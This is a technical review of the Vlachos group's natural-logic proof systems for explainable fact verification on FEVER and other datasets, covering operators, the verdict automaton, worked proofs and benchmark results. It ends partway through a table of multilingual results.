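# Natural-logic proofs for explainable fact verification: the work of Andreas Vlachos's group

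## How a natural-logic proof turns evidence into a verdict

Fact verification is the task of deciding whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or is not enough to tell. It automates work that journalists do by hand, and a single claim can take a trained fact-checker hours or days, according to Thorne (2022) in *Evidence-based verification and correction of textual claims*. In a typical system, a retriever searches a collection of documents for sentences relevant to the claim, then a second component compares the claim with those sentences and returns a verdict of Supported, Refuted or Not Enough Information.

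Much of the research relies on FEVER, a large dataset of claims that Thorne developed with colleagues during a doctorate at Cambridge. One group of annotators took facts from Wikipedia sentences and turned them into claims by paraphrasing them, negating them, making them more specific or more general, or substituting similar or dissimilar information. A different group labelled each claim and picked out the Wikipedia sentences that justified the label. FEVER has 145,449 claims for training and 19,998 each for development and testing, and the development and test sets contain the three verdicts in equal shares. About a tenth of the development claims need more than one sentence of evidence. Claims labelled Not Enough Information come with no evidence, so a system has to work with whatever its retriever finds. Researchers report both label accuracy, which is the share of correct verdicts, and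 the FEVER score, which counts a correct verdict only if the system also returned at least one complete set of the right evidence sentences.

The component that compares claim and evidence is usually a neural network, which takes in both texts and outputs one of the three labels without any intermediate steps that a person could check. Some researchers highlight the words in the evidence that seem to have mattered most, and others have a model write a summary of the reasons. As Aly, Strong and Vlachos (2023) point out in *QA-NatVer*, nothing guarantees that such an explanation matches how the network arrived at its label. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the system used to reach its verdict, and plausible if people find it convincing. A fluent summary can be plausible even if it is unrelated to how the network computed the label.

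Andreas Vlachos's group at the University of Cambridge builds systems that derive the verdict on a claim from a short proof. The system splits the claim into spans of consecutive words and aligns each with the relevant span of evidence. It then labels each pair with an operator (a "NatOp" in the papers), which is a set relation such as equivalence or negation, and a fixed automaton turns the sequence of operators into a verdict. The group has published four such systems. *ProoFVer* (Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos, 2022) trains a text-generating model to write whole proofs. QA-NatVer needs only a few dozen annotated proofs because it chooses operators by asking a language model yes-or-no questions. Zero-NatVer, presented in *Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models* (Strong, Aly and Vlachos, 2024), uses no annotated proofs. *TabVer* (Aly and Vlachos, 2024) extends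 the method to tables, where checking a claim may require arithmetic.

### Natural logic before fact verification

Natural logic is a way of reasoning directly on sentences, without translating them into a formal language. It compares two sentences part by part and uses the set relations between the parts to work out whether one sentence follows from the other. The idea goes back to Aristotle's syllogisms. Johan van Benthem revived it in the 1980s, and in 1991 Sánchez Valencia developed a "monotonicity calculus" that explains inferences based on one set containing another. For example, "nobody can enter without a passport" follows from "nobody can enter without a valid passport" because valid passports are a subset of passports. But the calculus could not express that two things exclude each other, so it could not infer "Stimpy is not a poodle" from "Stimpy is a cat".

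Bill MacCartney and Christopher Manning added exclusion to natural logic in NatLog, a program they first described in 2007. They explained its theory in a later paper, *An extended model of natural logic*. The program finds a series of edits that turns a premise into a hypothesis, assigns a relation to each edit, and combines these into a relation between the two sentences. They built it partly because full translation into logic had worked badly on ordinary text. An earlier system that converted sentences into first-order logic found proofs for less than 4% of the problems in a standard test of textual inference.

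*NaturalLI* (Angeli and Manning, 2014) used the same relations to search a database of 270 million entries for a premise that would prove or disprove a given statement. It also reduced the combining of relations to a three-state automaton. Vlachos's group adopted this automaton, with the evidence as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis.

### The seven operators

A word, phrase or sentence stands for a set. "Cat" stands for the set of all cats, a proper name for a set with one member, and a sentence for the set of possible situations in which it is true. Two sets x and y divide a universe U into four regions (in both, only in x, only in y, in neither). Each region is either empty or not, which makes sixteen cases. In nine of them, x or y is empty or equals U. MacCartney and Manning set these aside because phrases such as "round square cupola" are rare in ordinary speech. The remaining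 seven cases are the operators.

The papers define the relations for a pair x and y but seldom state which of the two belongs to the claim. Here x is always the evidence span and y the claim span, so forward entailment means that the claim span follows from the evidence span. This agrees with the plain-English labels that Krishna and colleagues wrote for test subjects with no knowledge of natural logic, where the label for reverse entailment is "Incomplete Evidence". The examples below are MacCartney and Manning's.

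| Operator | Set relation | Evidence span | Claim span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | x = y | couch | sofa |
| Forward entailment | x ⊂ y | crow | bird |
| Reverse entailment | x ⊃ y | European | French |
| Negation | x ∩ y = ∅ and x ∪ y = U | human | nonhuman |
| Alternation | x ∩ y = ∅ and x ∪ y ≠ U | cat | dog |
| Cover | x ∩ y ≠ ∅ and x ∪ y = U | animal | nonhuman |
| Independence | all other cases | hungry | hippo |

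Negation and alternation both express exclusion, but only negation requires the two terms to cover every case, as human and nonhuman do. Cat and dog are an alternation because plenty of things are neither. Most opposites in everyday language, such as hot and cold, are alternations, and so are the names of two different people or places.

Two terms are related by cover when they overlap and together include everything, as "animal" and "nonhuman" do. All four of the group's systems leave this relation out because it hardly ever occurs. Krishna and colleagues give "not a novel" and "fiction" as a pair where cover would apply, and assign the independence relation instead.

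### The automaton

Reaching a verdict on the whole claim requires combining the operators. MacCartney and Manning combine relations with a join, which takes the relation between x and y and the relation between y and z and gives whatever follows about x and z. For example, fish and humans exclude each other (alternation), and "human" and "nonhuman" are complements (negation), so all fish are nonhuman (forward entailment). Of the 49 possible joins, 32 have one definite result. The other 17 leave several relations possible, and NatLog treats them as independence.

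Angeli and Manning sorted the seven relations into three groups, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't require the exact relation. Equivalence and forward entailment mean that the conclusion follows; negation and alternation mean that it is false; reverse entailment, cover and independence don't determine either. They found that tracking the group is enough, since two relations in the same group always lead to the same group at the next step. The groups are the states of the automaton, and Krishna and colleagues renamed these states Supported, Refuted and Not Enough Information. (One caption in *ProoFVer* matches the letters N and R to the wrong verdicts; the body of the paper has them right.) The automaton starts in Supported, because the two sentences are identical before any edit, and the state it stops in is the verdict.

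| Operator | From Supported | From Refuted | From Not Enough Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Supported | Refuted | Not Enough Information |
| Forward entailment | Supported | Not Enough Information | Not Enough Information |
| Reverse entailment | Not Enough Information | Refuted | Not Enough Information |
| Negation | Refuted | Supported | Not Enough Information |
| Alternation | Refuted | Not Enough Information | Not Enough Information |
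| Cover (dropped by the group) | Not Enough Information | Supported | Not Enough Information |
| Independence | Not Enough Information | Not Enough Information | Not Enough Information |

Two negations lead back to Supported because the complement of a complement is the original set: whatever is not nonhuman is human. Two alternations do not, because knowing that x excludes y and y excludes z doesn't tell us whether x and z are the same. If x is "cat" and y is "dog", for example, z could be "cat" or "horse". Krishna and colleagues keep negation and alternation separate because they consider the cases that call for each to be clearly distinct in fact verification. In the automaton, the choice between them does not matter until the second contradiction in a proof, where it matters a great deal.

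The two entailments swap roles once the automaton is in Refuted. Suppose the evidence has "cat" where the claim so far has "dog". Narrowing "dog" to "poodle" keeps the contradiction, since no cat is a poodle. Widening it to "animal" removes the contradiction, so the automaton moves to Not Enough Information.

Once a proof reaches the Not Enough Information state, no operator can move it to another state. If the evidence establishes only that someone is European, the claim that this person is French goes beyond it, and comparing other spans later can't supply the missing information. MacCartney and Manning observe that joining relations can lose information but never recover it. When they joined relations drawn at random, it took five joins on average before nothing was known about how the two ends of the chain were related. A single wrongly assigned independence operator therefore spoils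 the whole proof, and longer proofs have more chances for this error. Strong and colleagues designed Zero-NatVer's order of preference among competing operators to keep the system from entering this state by mistake. Angeli and Manning had suggested a softer rule for uncertain inference, in which the automaton stays in its current state and the proof's confidence score drops.

The order of the operators also affects the verdict. Forward entailment followed by alternation ends in Refuted, but alternation followed by forward entailment ends in Not Enough Information. ProoFVer writes its proofs in the word order of the claim, so reordering a claim can change its verdict. Given the evidence "Ada is a surgeon in Lima", the claim "Ada is a doctor in Quito" is Refuted, but "In Quito, Ada is a doctor" gets Not Enough Information, even though the matching spans have the same operators. Krishna and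 colleagues acknowledge that natural logic itself prescribes no order.

The table shows that removing cover has little effect. From Supported, cover and independence lead to the same state. The verdict can change only where cover would have followed a contradiction and restored Supported.

Words like "no" and "not" reverse the direction of entailment. Every cat is an animal, but "no cat barks" does not imply "no animal barks"; instead, "no animal barks" implies "no cat barks". Natural logic therefore swaps forward and reverse entailment under a negative word before the operator reaches the automaton. In the inference about Stimpy, changing "cat" to "dog" is an alternation and leads to Refuted. Inserting "not" is a negation and leads back to Supported. Changing "dog" to "poodle" would by itself be reverse entailment, but under "not" it becomes forward entailment, so the automaton stays in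 Supported. In ProoFVer, the operators go straight from the model that writes the proof to the automaton, so the model has to generate the adjusted operator itself. Aly and Vlachos observe that most claims contain no words that reverse entailment, so this adjustment is usually unnecessary.

### Four proofs, step by step

Krishna and colleagues introduce ProoFVer with an example in which the claim describes a work as a short story and the evidence describes it as a novel. The proof has three pairs of spans. The spans in the first pair mean the same thing, so the operator is equivalence and the automaton stays in Supported. The second pair is "short story" and "novel". Nothing can be both, but many things are neither, so the operator is alternation and the automaton moves to Refuted. The third pair consists of two names for the same entity, so the operator is equivalence again and the automaton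 stays in Refuted, which is the verdict. If the evidence had read "is not a short story", the second operator would have been negation and the verdict would have been the same.

Krishna and colleagues also present three proofs that went wrong. They attribute all three failures to well-known limitations of natural logic, but this explanation fits two of them better than the third.

One claim is that the television series *Psych* "is neither a drama nor comedy". The evidence describes it as a comedy drama, so the right verdict is Refuted. ProoFVer split the claim into "Psych", "is neither a drama" and "nor comedy", and assigned equivalence, negation and negation. The automaton went from Supported to Refuted and back to Supported. Each negation looks reasonable for its own pair of spans, but the automaton treats the second as undoing the first, although the claim makes two separate denials.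 Choosing the operators more carefully would not have fixed the proof. A comedy drama and a comedy that is not a drama exclude each other, but a series can be neither, so for the sentence as a whole the first change is strictly an alternation. The same holds for the second change, and two alternations end in Not Enough Information, which is also wrong. The problem is how the logic combines steps, and a system can avoid it by keeping "is neither a drama nor comedy" as one span, which needs only one operator. QA-NatVer can merge neighbouring spans like this.

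ProoFVer failed on the claim that the song "Hot Right Now" "is mistakenly attributed to DJ Fresh" for a different reason. It chose the wrong operator. According to the evidence, the song is a single by DJ Fresh, so the right verdict is again Refuted. ProoFVer assigned equivalence to the title, forward entailment to "is mistakenly attributed" against "is a single by", and equivalence to the name, so the automaton stayed in Supported. When Krishna and colleagues deleted "mistakenly" from the claim, the operators stayed the same, so the adverb had not affected them. The right operator was alternation, because a song by DJ Fresh cannot be mistakenly attributed to him, and it would have left the automaton in Refuted. Natural logic gives little help in choosing the right operator. Angeli and Manning had similar trouble with adverbs, and MacCartney and Manning, who discuss adjectives such as "former"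 and "alleged", admit that they have no complete account of how such words behave.

The remaining claim is that North Vietnam "existed from 1934 to 1940 and at no other time", where the evidence gives 1945 to 1976. ProoFVer aligned "existed from 1934" with "1945" and "to 1940" with "1976", and marked both pairs as alternations. After the equivalence for the name, these moved the automaton from Supported to Refuted and then to Not Enough Information. The words "and at no other time" had no counterpart in the evidence, and by then their operator could not change the verdict. Each alternation is correct on its own, since 1934 is not 1945 and 1940 is not 1976. The proof failed to refute the claim because both years are wrong; if one had been right, the automaton would still have been in Refuted after the third span. To reach the correct verdict, a system would have to read the two years as the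 ends of a period and work out that the periods do not overlap. Krishna and colleagues regard that as beyond the expressive power of natural logic. Aly and Vlachos set out to close this kind of gap in TabVer by adding arithmetic to the proof.

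## Building proofs for Wikipedia claims with many or few training examples

The automaton is fixed, so the accuracy of a verdict depends on three earlier steps: cutting the claim into spans, aligning them with evidence, and choosing an operator for each pair. ProoFVer trains one model to do all three at once, while QA-NatVer uses a separate component for each.

| | ProoFVer | QA-NatVer |
|---|---|---|
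| Cutting the claim into spans | The model decides where each span ends | A chunker makes short spans, and the system also tries merging up to four neighbours |
| Aligning spans with evidence | The model copies a span from any evidence sentence | A word aligner proposes a span in each sentence, and the system keeps the best match |
| Choosing operators | The model writes the operator after each pair | A language model answers yes-or-no questions about each pair |
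| Training proofs | About 145,000, derived mostly by program | 32 in the main experiments, written by hand |

### How ProoFVer writes a proof

ProoFVer is built on BART, a pretrained language model that reads one text and generates another. The input is the claim followed by the five evidence sentences that the retriever ranked highest. The output is a series of triples, each with a claim span in curly brackets, an evidence span in square brackets, and an operator.

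Without constraints, such a model could misquote the evidence or skip part of the claim. Krishna and colleagues prevent this by limiting which words it can generate at each point. Inside curly brackets, the model can only copy the next words of the claim, in order. Inside square brackets, it can start at any word of the evidence but then has to copy consecutive words. After the closing square bracket, it must produce an operator. The next triple starts where the previous claim span ended, and the proof is complete when the whole claim has been copied. Spans have at most seven words.

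These constraints guarantee that a proof covers the whole claim and quotes the evidence accurately, but the model has to learn from its training proofs which spans belong together and which operator is right for each pair.

Krishna and colleagues tested how much this freedom to choose spans matters. When they fixed the claim spans in advance and offered only five candidate evidence spans for each, accuracy on the development set fell from 80.23% to 77.42%. In another variant, the model wrote a separate proof for each evidence sentence, and the majority verdict became the final verdict. This lowered test accuracy from 79.25% to 74.18%. On development claims that need several sentences of evidence, the variant was 60.1% accurate, compared with 67.45% for the standard system.

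### Where the training proofs came from

FEVER provides verdicts and evidence sentences but no proofs, so Krishna and colleagues wrote a program to derive them. The program first splits the claim into phrases with a chunker and merges any phrase that lacks a content word with the next one. A word aligner then matches each phrase with words in each evidence sentence. If several sentences contain a match, the program generally keeps the most similar one, and if none is similar enough, it marks the phrase as having no counterpart. When the evidence comes from two Wikipedia pages, the program inserts the hyperlinked name that connects them.

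Choosing the operators is harder. With six operators available, a claim with five pairs has 7,776 possible sequences. The program fills in as many operators as it can by looking at each pair separately:

- Identical spans get equivalence, and spans that differ only by a negative word get negation.
- A claim span without a counterpart gets reverse entailment, because the evidence doesn't cover it, unless the span contains a negative word.
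- For paraphrases, the program looks up the relation in PPDB, a database of paraphrase pairs. For single words it uses WordNet, a dictionary organised by meaning.
- For named entities, it uses Wikidata, a database of facts about them. Two names for the same entity are equivalent. Two entities with a common parent, such as the films *Rashomon* and *Inception*, are alternations.

Some pairs still have no operator after this. The program tries every possibility for them and discards the sequences that would take the automaton to the wrong verdict. This left just two candidates for 93.59% of claims, probably because two different operators can take the automaton to the same verdict. Suppose one operator is missing and all the others are equivalence. If the verdict is Supported, the missing operator could be equivalence or forward entailment. If the verdict is Refuted, it could be negation or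 alternation, and if the verdict is Not Enough Information, it could be reverse entailment or independence.

The program chooses between the remaining candidates using the logs that FEVER's annotators left when they wrote the claims. These record how each annotator changed the original Wikipedia sentence, and comparing that sentence with the claim shows where. For example, if the annotator paraphrased a phrase and the claim is still supported, the program picks the sequence with equivalence at that point, or with negation if the annotator negated the phrase.

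When Krishna and colleagues skipped this last filter and picked arbitrarily among the remaining candidates, development accuracy fell from 80.23% to 58.29%. This was probably because the model couldn't learn a consistent link between pairs of spans and operators. Wrong verdicts in the training proofs can't explain the drop, since every candidate led to the correct verdict.

The method therefore avoids annotating whole proofs, but it still needs a lot of human work. Besides using the logs, Krishna and colleagues assigned operators by hand to the 500 most frequent Wikidata relations and to the 2.55% of FEVER claims for which no candidate survived the filters. They also tried replacing most of the logs with a classifier that predicts how the annotator changed the sentence. ProoFVer reached 64.65% on the development set when the classifier was trained on 1,800 logged claims, and 78.61% when it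 was trained on 60,000. A similar system for a new dataset would need a comparable record of how its claims were written, or some other way to choose between operators that lead to the same verdict.

### ProoFVer's accuracy and robustness

Krishna and colleagues compared ProoFVer with three neural classifiers: KGAT, CorefBERT and a system by Dominik Stammbach. Retrieval strongly affects FEVER results, so they ran ProoFVer once with the sentence retriever that KGAT and CorefBERT use and once with Stammbach's.

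| Retriever | System | Test accuracy | FEVER score | Stability error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGAT's | ProoFVer | 79.25% | 74.37% | 6.21% |
| KGAT's | CorefBERT | 75.96% | 72.30% | 10.27% |
| KGAT's | KGAT | 74.07% | 70.38% | 12.35% |
| Stammbach's | ProoFVer | 79.47% | 76.82% | 5.73% |
| Stammbach's | Stammbach's classifier | 79.16% | 76.78% | 9.36% |

ProoFVer beats CorefBERT by more than three points, but it leads Stammbach's classifier by only 0.31 points, or about 60 of the 19,998 test claims. Still, the result shows that a system can derive its verdicts entirely from proofs and be as accurate as a strong classifier of the time.

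The differences in robustness are larger. Once a system has enough evidence to support or refute a claim, additional sentences from the retriever shouldn't change its verdict. Krishna and colleagues introduced the stability error rate, the percentage of claims for which extra evidence changes a verdict of Supported or Refuted. The rate was 5.73% for ProoFVer and 9.36% for Stammbach's classifier. It measures consistency rather than correctness, so a system that keeps a wrong verdict can also have a low rate.

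Another test used Symmetric FEVER, a set of counterfactual examples designed to expose classifiers that rely on a claim's wording instead of the evidence. Classifiers can learn to do this from the original FEVER data, where the wording of a claim often hints at its verdict. ProoFVer got 81.70% of the Symmetric FEVER test examples right, compared with 68.49% for CorefBERT and 65.73% for KGAT.

The gap almost disappeared after the systems trained on Symmetric FEVER's 708 development examples, with ProoFVer reaching 85.88% and CorefBERT 85.45%. But CorefBERT's score on FEVER's own development set fell from 88.26% to 78.79%, while ProoFVer's fell only from 89.07% to 86.41%. These figures are higher than those above because the systems received the correct evidence. Krishna and colleagues attribute the classifiers' drop in scores mainly to the change in the mix of verdicts, since Symmetric FEVER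 has no claims labelled Not Enough Information.

A model can also be this robust without proofs. Aly and colleagues later tested DeBERTa, a newer language model, after training it on general datasets about whether one sentence follows from another and then on 32 FEVER claims. It scored 83.1% on Symmetric FEVER, slightly more than the 82.1% they measured for the fully trained ProoFVer. On FEVER 2.0, a set of claims written to fool fact-verification systems, ProoFVer scored 82.79%, a negligible lead of about two claims out of 766 over the previous best of 82.51%.

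When Krishna and colleagues published their paper in 2022, ProoFVer had the highest label accuracy on the FEVER leaderboard and the second-highest FEVER score, behind a system that was then unpublished. *BEVERS* (DeHaven and Scott, 2023) describes a pipeline of standard components with carefully tuned settings. It reached 80.24% accuracy and a FEVER score of 77.70%, ahead of ProoFVer on both. Its classifier judges each evidence sentence separately and all of them together, and a second model combines the results. A version with a smaller language model also beat ProoFVer's FEVER score, with 76.89%, but not its accuracy. By March 2026, ProoFVer's account was third on CodaLab's *Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Challenge* leaderboard, behind BEVERS and a system listed only under the user name "Dani".

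### Using proofs to decide when to stop retrieving

Switching to Stammbach's retriever raised ProoFVer's FEVER score by 2.45 points, much more than it raised accuracy, so better retrieval was an obvious next step. Some claims need evidence from several documents, and a retriever has to decide after each round whether to look for more. Aly and Vlachos (2022), in *Natural Logic-guided Autoregressive Multi-hop Document Retrieval for Fact Verification*, use a proof to make this decision. Their system, AdMIRaL, aligns the claim with the evidence found so far and continues searching if any aligned pair gets the independence operator. For the claim that an Iraqi comedian hosted the 66th Primetime Emmy Awards, the first document names Seth Meyers as host but doesn't give his nationality, so the system looks for another document. AdMIRaL also treats forward and reverse entailment as independence.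 Evidence that someone has been to Tunisia doesn't settle whether they have been to Africa until another document links the two places. AdMIRaL detected 93% of the cases in which evidence was insufficient, and 70% of its "insufficient" judgements were right, compared with 87% and 61% for an ordinary classifier. The effect on retrieval was modest. For FEVER claims that need two documents, recall among the top five results was 0.71, compared with 0.69 when the system always continued and 0.74 when it always made the right decision. Stopping early doesn't save much computing time either, because writing the proof takes at least as long as another round of retrieval.

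### How QA-NatVer builds a proof

QA-NatVer takes its evidence from AdMIRaL's document retriever and Stammbach's sentence ranker. Aly and colleagues designed it for cases where the resources used to build ProoFVer's training proofs don't exist, as in most languages other than English. They annotated 68 FEVER claims with proofs by hand and trained it on 32 of them in most experiments.

The system splits the claim with the same chunker as ProoFVer's training program, but it also merges up to four neighbouring chunks into longer spans, so it can consider several ways of splitting the claim. For each span, a word aligner finds the corresponding words in every evidence sentence. The system then chooses among these by similarity of meaning, favouring sentences that the retriever ranked highly.

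To choose an operator, QA-NatVer puts questions to an instruction-tuned language model, which is a model trained to follow written instructions across many tasks. Each operator except independence has its own yes-or-no questions. For the claim span "in New Jersey" and the evidence span "in New Orleans", they include:

| Operator | Question |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | Is "in New Jersey" a paraphrase of "in New Orleans"? |
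| Forward entailment | Given the premise "in New Orleans", does the hypothesis "in New Jersey" hold? |
| Reverse entailment | Does "in New Jersey" entail "in New Orleans"? |
| Negation | Is the phrase "in New Jersey" a negation of "in New Orleans"? |
| Alternation | Does "in New Jersey" exclude "in New Orleans"? |

An operator can have several phrasings of its question, t₁ to tₖ. For a claim span c and an evidence span e, the score of an answer a (Yes or No) is its average log-probability over these phrasings:

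score(a) = (1/k) · [log p(a | c, e, t₁) + … + log p(a | c, e, tₖ)]

The operator applies if Yes scores higher than No. If several operators apply, the system takes the one with the highest score for Yes. If none applies, it assigns independence.

Because spans can be merged, a claim has many possible proofs. A claim with eight chunks can be divided in 108 ways, but these use only 26 different spans, and the system questions the model about each span once. It then selects the proof with the highest total of two scores, sₚ + sᵥ:

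- sₚ is the average of the Yes scores for the operators in the proof. Independence has no question, so it counts as 0.5, the lowest value at which Yes could win.
- sᵥ comes from a separate question about the claim as a whole. The model reads the full claim with all the evidence, and sᵥ is the probability it gives to the verdict that the proof reaches.

(Anyone reimplementing this should note that the paper defines the Yes score as a log-probability, which is never positive, but uses a probability of 0.5 for independence. The two have to be on the same scale before averaging.)

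Aly and colleagues illustrate the selection with a claim that an author "was incapable of writing", for which the evidence is "She also wrote four books". The chunker splits the phrase into "was incapable" and "of writing". The aligner matches the first chunk with "She also wrote four" and the second with "books". Neither pair makes much sense alone, so both are assigned the independence relation, and the proof ends in Not Enough Information. When the system merges the two chunks, it compares "was incapable of writing" with "She also wrote four books". The model answers yes to the negation question, and the proof ends in Refuted.

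An example with invented probabilities shows why the merged version scores higher. Suppose the only other span is the author's name, with equivalence at 0.9, and the model gives negation 0.8 for the merged span. On the whole-claim question, it gives Refuted 0.7 and Not Enough Information 0.2. The split proof then has sₚ = (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 ≈ 0.63 and a total of about 0.63 + 0.2 = 0.83. The merged proof has sₚ = (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85 and a total of 0.85 + 0.7 = 1.55, so the system chooses it.

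Under the set definitions, the operator should be alternation, because someone can be capable of writing without having written four books. The verdict is the same because this is the only contradiction in the proof.

### QA-NatVer's results and what each part contributes

Aly and colleagues compared the systems on FEVER's development set after training them on 16, 32 or 64 claims. Most versions of QA-NatVer use BART0, an instruction-tuned BART, as does T-Few, a method for training classifiers on few examples. DeBERTa-NLI is the DeBERTa classifier already trained on general inference data. The figures are averages over five runs, and random guessing would score about 33%.

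| System | 16 claims | 32 claims | 64 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| QA-NatVer with Flan-T5 | – | 70.3% | 71.6% |
| QA-NatVer with BART0 | 60.2% | 64.0% | 65.5% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 55.2% | 59.7% | 63.4% |
| T-Few | 53.4% | 59.4% | 61.6% |
| ProoFVer | 33.7% | 36.2% | 37.7% |

With only a few dozen training examples, ProoFVer barely beats guessing, whereas the version trained on all of FEVER reaches 78.5%. So few examples are evidently not enough to teach a model to write whole proofs. QA-NatVer's questions resemble tasks its language model was already trained on, so the model has less to learn.

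T-Few is the fairest comparison for QA-NatVer because the two share a language model, and QA-NatVer leads it by 4.6 points with 32 training claims. QA-NatVer's lead over DeBERTa-NLI shrinks from 5.0 points with 16 claims to 2.1 with 64, so the advantage of proofs over an ordinary classifier may be limited to very small training sets. QA-NatVer's highest score, 70.3%, was with Flan-T5, a three-billion-parameter model already trained on inference tasks. Aly and colleagues didn't run T-Few with Flan-T5, so it is unclear how much of that score is due to the proof method. On Symmetric FEVER, QA-NatVer scored 80.9% with BART0 and 85.8% with Flan-T5.

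Aly and colleagues also removed parts of the BART0 system to measure how much each contributed. Without merged spans, accuracy fell from 64.0% to 56.3%, the largest loss from removing a single part. This fits the example above, where splitting a phrase in the wrong place produced two independence operators and made a correct verdict impossible. Without sᵥ, the system selected proofs by their operator scores alone, and accuracy fell to 60.3%.

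In the remaining test, Aly and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no questions with a single prompt that described all six operators, gave five examples of each and asked for the right one. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) reached 52.1% and Llama 2, with 13 billion parameters, reached 47.4%. Both models chose the independence operator too often. Aly and colleagues report the ChatGPT result as a drop of 11.9 points, but this variant also lacked merged spans. QA-NatVer scores 56.3% without merging, which is 4.2 points above ChatGPT and 8.9 above Llama 2. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the questions either, because QA-NatVer's model had trained on the annotated proofs, while the other two only saw examples in the prompt.

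## Building proofs for real-world claims, other languages and tables

QA-NatVer needs only a few dozen annotated proofs, but someone who knows natural logic has to write them, and the FEVER claims it was trained on are artificial. Strong and colleagues designed Zero-NatVer to work without annotated proofs, and tested it on claims about climate, health and science, and on claims in five languages other than English. TabVer, which Aly and Vlachos published in the same year, is still trained on a few dozen annotated claims, but it can use tables as evidence and do arithmetic on them.

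### How Zero-NatVer builds a proof

Zero-NatVer uses Llama3-8B, an instruction-tuned model with eight billion parameters, for every step before the automaton. Strong and colleagues did not train the model further. They used 100 claims from Symmetric FEVER while writing the prompts, but only to check the format of the output.

The model starts by splitting the claim into spans. At each step it can either copy the next piece of the claim or start a new line, so it can't skip, add or change words. QA-NatVer instead relies on a separate chunker, which must exist for the claim's language.

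The model then reads the claim, the evidence and the list of spans, and writes the matching evidence for each span. It can't use words that appear in the claim but not in the evidence, though it can still produce words found in neither. For 12.4% of spans, the output contained text that wasn't in the evidence, so the system deletes anything that isn't a run of words from the evidence. Strong and colleagues found that a stricter rule, which allowed only words from the evidence, made it hard for the model to combine pieces of evidence that weren't next to each other.

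After each alignment, the model can add a comment on how the evidence bears on the span. The comment is free text and doesn't appear in the proof. A keyword search looks in it for a signal that the evidence supports or refutes the span, and the signal limits which operators the system considers:

| Signal | Operators considered |
|---|---|
| Supports | Equivalence, forward entailment |
| Refutes | Negation, reverse entailment, alternation |
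| None | All five |

Like QA-NatVer, Zero-NatVer chooses among these operators with yes-or-no questions. It has ten questions per operator, which the language model wrote itself. For an aligned pair a and an operator o with questions T₁ to T₁₀, the score is a weighted average of the probabilities of a Yes:

score(o, a) = w₁ · p(Yes | T₁, a) + … + w₁₀ · p(Yes | T₁₀, a)

The weights add up to 1 and reflect how confidently the model answers each question across the whole dataset, so computing them requires a batch of claims but not their verdicts. The system assigns an operator whose score is above 0.5. Often several qualify, and the system then takes the first in this order: equivalence, negation, forward entailment, reverse entailment, alternation. If none qualifies, it assigns independence.

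This order only partly achieves its purpose of keeping proofs out of the Not Enough Information state. It puts reverse entailment before alternation, although a proof in the Supported state moves to Not Enough Information under reverse entailment and to Refuted under alternation.

### Why the signal matters

Strong and colleagues illustrate the method with the claim "Oliver Twist, a novel by Dickens, was published before The Pickwick Papers". According to the evidence, *The Pickwick Papers* came out in 1836 and *Oliver Twist* in 1837. The model aligns the span "was published before" with the two parts of the evidence that give these years.

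This pair of spans isn't enough to choose an operator, because "was published before" doesn't identify which book the claim puts first. The evidence span mentions 1836 and then 1837, so the claim span could seem to follow from it. But the model's input included the whole claim when it aligned the spans, and it generated a comment that the evidence refutes the expression because *Oliver Twist* appeared after *The Pickwick Papers*. This signal rules out equivalence and forward entailment, and the system chooses negation. The spans on either side, which name the two books, get equivalence. The automaton moves from Supported to Refuted and stays there.

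Strictly, the operator should be alternation, since two books can also come out at the same time. Several of the negation questions are only about whether both expressions can be true at once, and the right answer is no for alternations too. Negation comes before alternation in the fixed order, so Zero-NatVer probably labels many alternations as negations. This can change the verdict of any proof with a second contradiction.

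Strong and colleagues measured how much each part contributed on four English datasets. Removing the signals lowered average accuracy by 6.78 points, and by almost 15 points on the public-health claims. Lifting the constraints on the model's output lowered average accuracy by 2.82 points, and asking one question per operator instead of ten lowered it by 2.79. Weighting the questions added only 0.45 points, so anyone building a similar system could start with an unweighted average.

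### Accuracy on English claims

The four datasets differ in their claims and evidence. Climate-FEVER has real claims about climate change, each with five Wikipedia sentences. SciFact has 300 claims written by experts, with evidence from research papers. PubHealth has 987 real claims about public health, and the evidence is an expert's explanation of the verdict, which is more direct than what a retriever would usually find. Hover has 4,000 artificial claims that need evidence from several Wikipedia articles. In this test, PubHealth and Hover had only two possible verdicts, so random guessing would score about 50% on them.

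| System | Climate-FEVER | SciFact | PubHealth | Hover | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, asked directly | 58.6% | 57.0% | 78.2% | 57.0% | 62.7% |
| Zero-NatVer with Llama3-8B | 51.1% | 58.3% | 70.0% | 60.3% | 59.9% |
| QA-NatVer with Flan-T5, trained on 64 FEVER claims | 47.4% | 56.7% | 61.8% | 63.5% | 57.3% |
| ProoFVer, trained on all of FEVER | 43.4% | 49.2% | 61.2% | 57.9% | 52.9% |
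| QA-NatVer with Llama3-8B, untrained | 36.5% | 43.7% | 68.8% | 54.9% | 51.0% |

Zero-NatVer averages 59.93%, 8.96 points more than QA-NatVer with the same language model. That comparison favours Zero-NatVer, because QA-NatVer is designed to be trained on some data. Zero-NatVer leads the trained QA-NatVer by 2.59 points, and part of that may come from using Llama3, which QA-NatVer's code can't train. The trained QA-NatVer is better on Hover, whose claims resemble FEVER's. ProoFVer does poorly on the real-world claims despite its 145,000 training proofs, so what it learned from FEVER evidently doesn't transfer well.

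The more important comparison is with a prompt that builds no proof. Strong and colleagues also gave Llama3-8B the claim and the evidence and asked it to pick one of the three verdicts. This prompt averages about 62.7%, 2.8 points more than Zero-NatVer. It scores 7.5 points higher on Climate-FEVER and 8.2 higher on PubHealth, but 3.3 lower on Hover and 1.3 lower on SciFact, where the difference is four claims.

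Strong and colleagues reply that the direct results may be too optimistic. Llama3's 15 trillion training tokens probably included some of these datasets, so the model may have been trained on the correct verdicts. They consider Zero-NatVer's results more representative because its verdicts come from proofs. They did not test whether the model had memorized the verdicts. If it had, Zero-NatVer could benefit too, because the model receives the full claim and evidence before generating the comments that produce the signals. In the published figures, producing a proof lowers accuracy somewhat on average, though not on every dataset.

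### Accuracy in other languages

Strong and colleagues repeated the test on claims in Danish, Chinese and Arabic, and on a combined set of Russian and Ukrainian claims. For ProoFVer and QA-NatVer they used multilingual language models trained on FEVER.

| System | Danish | Chinese | Arabic | Russian and Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
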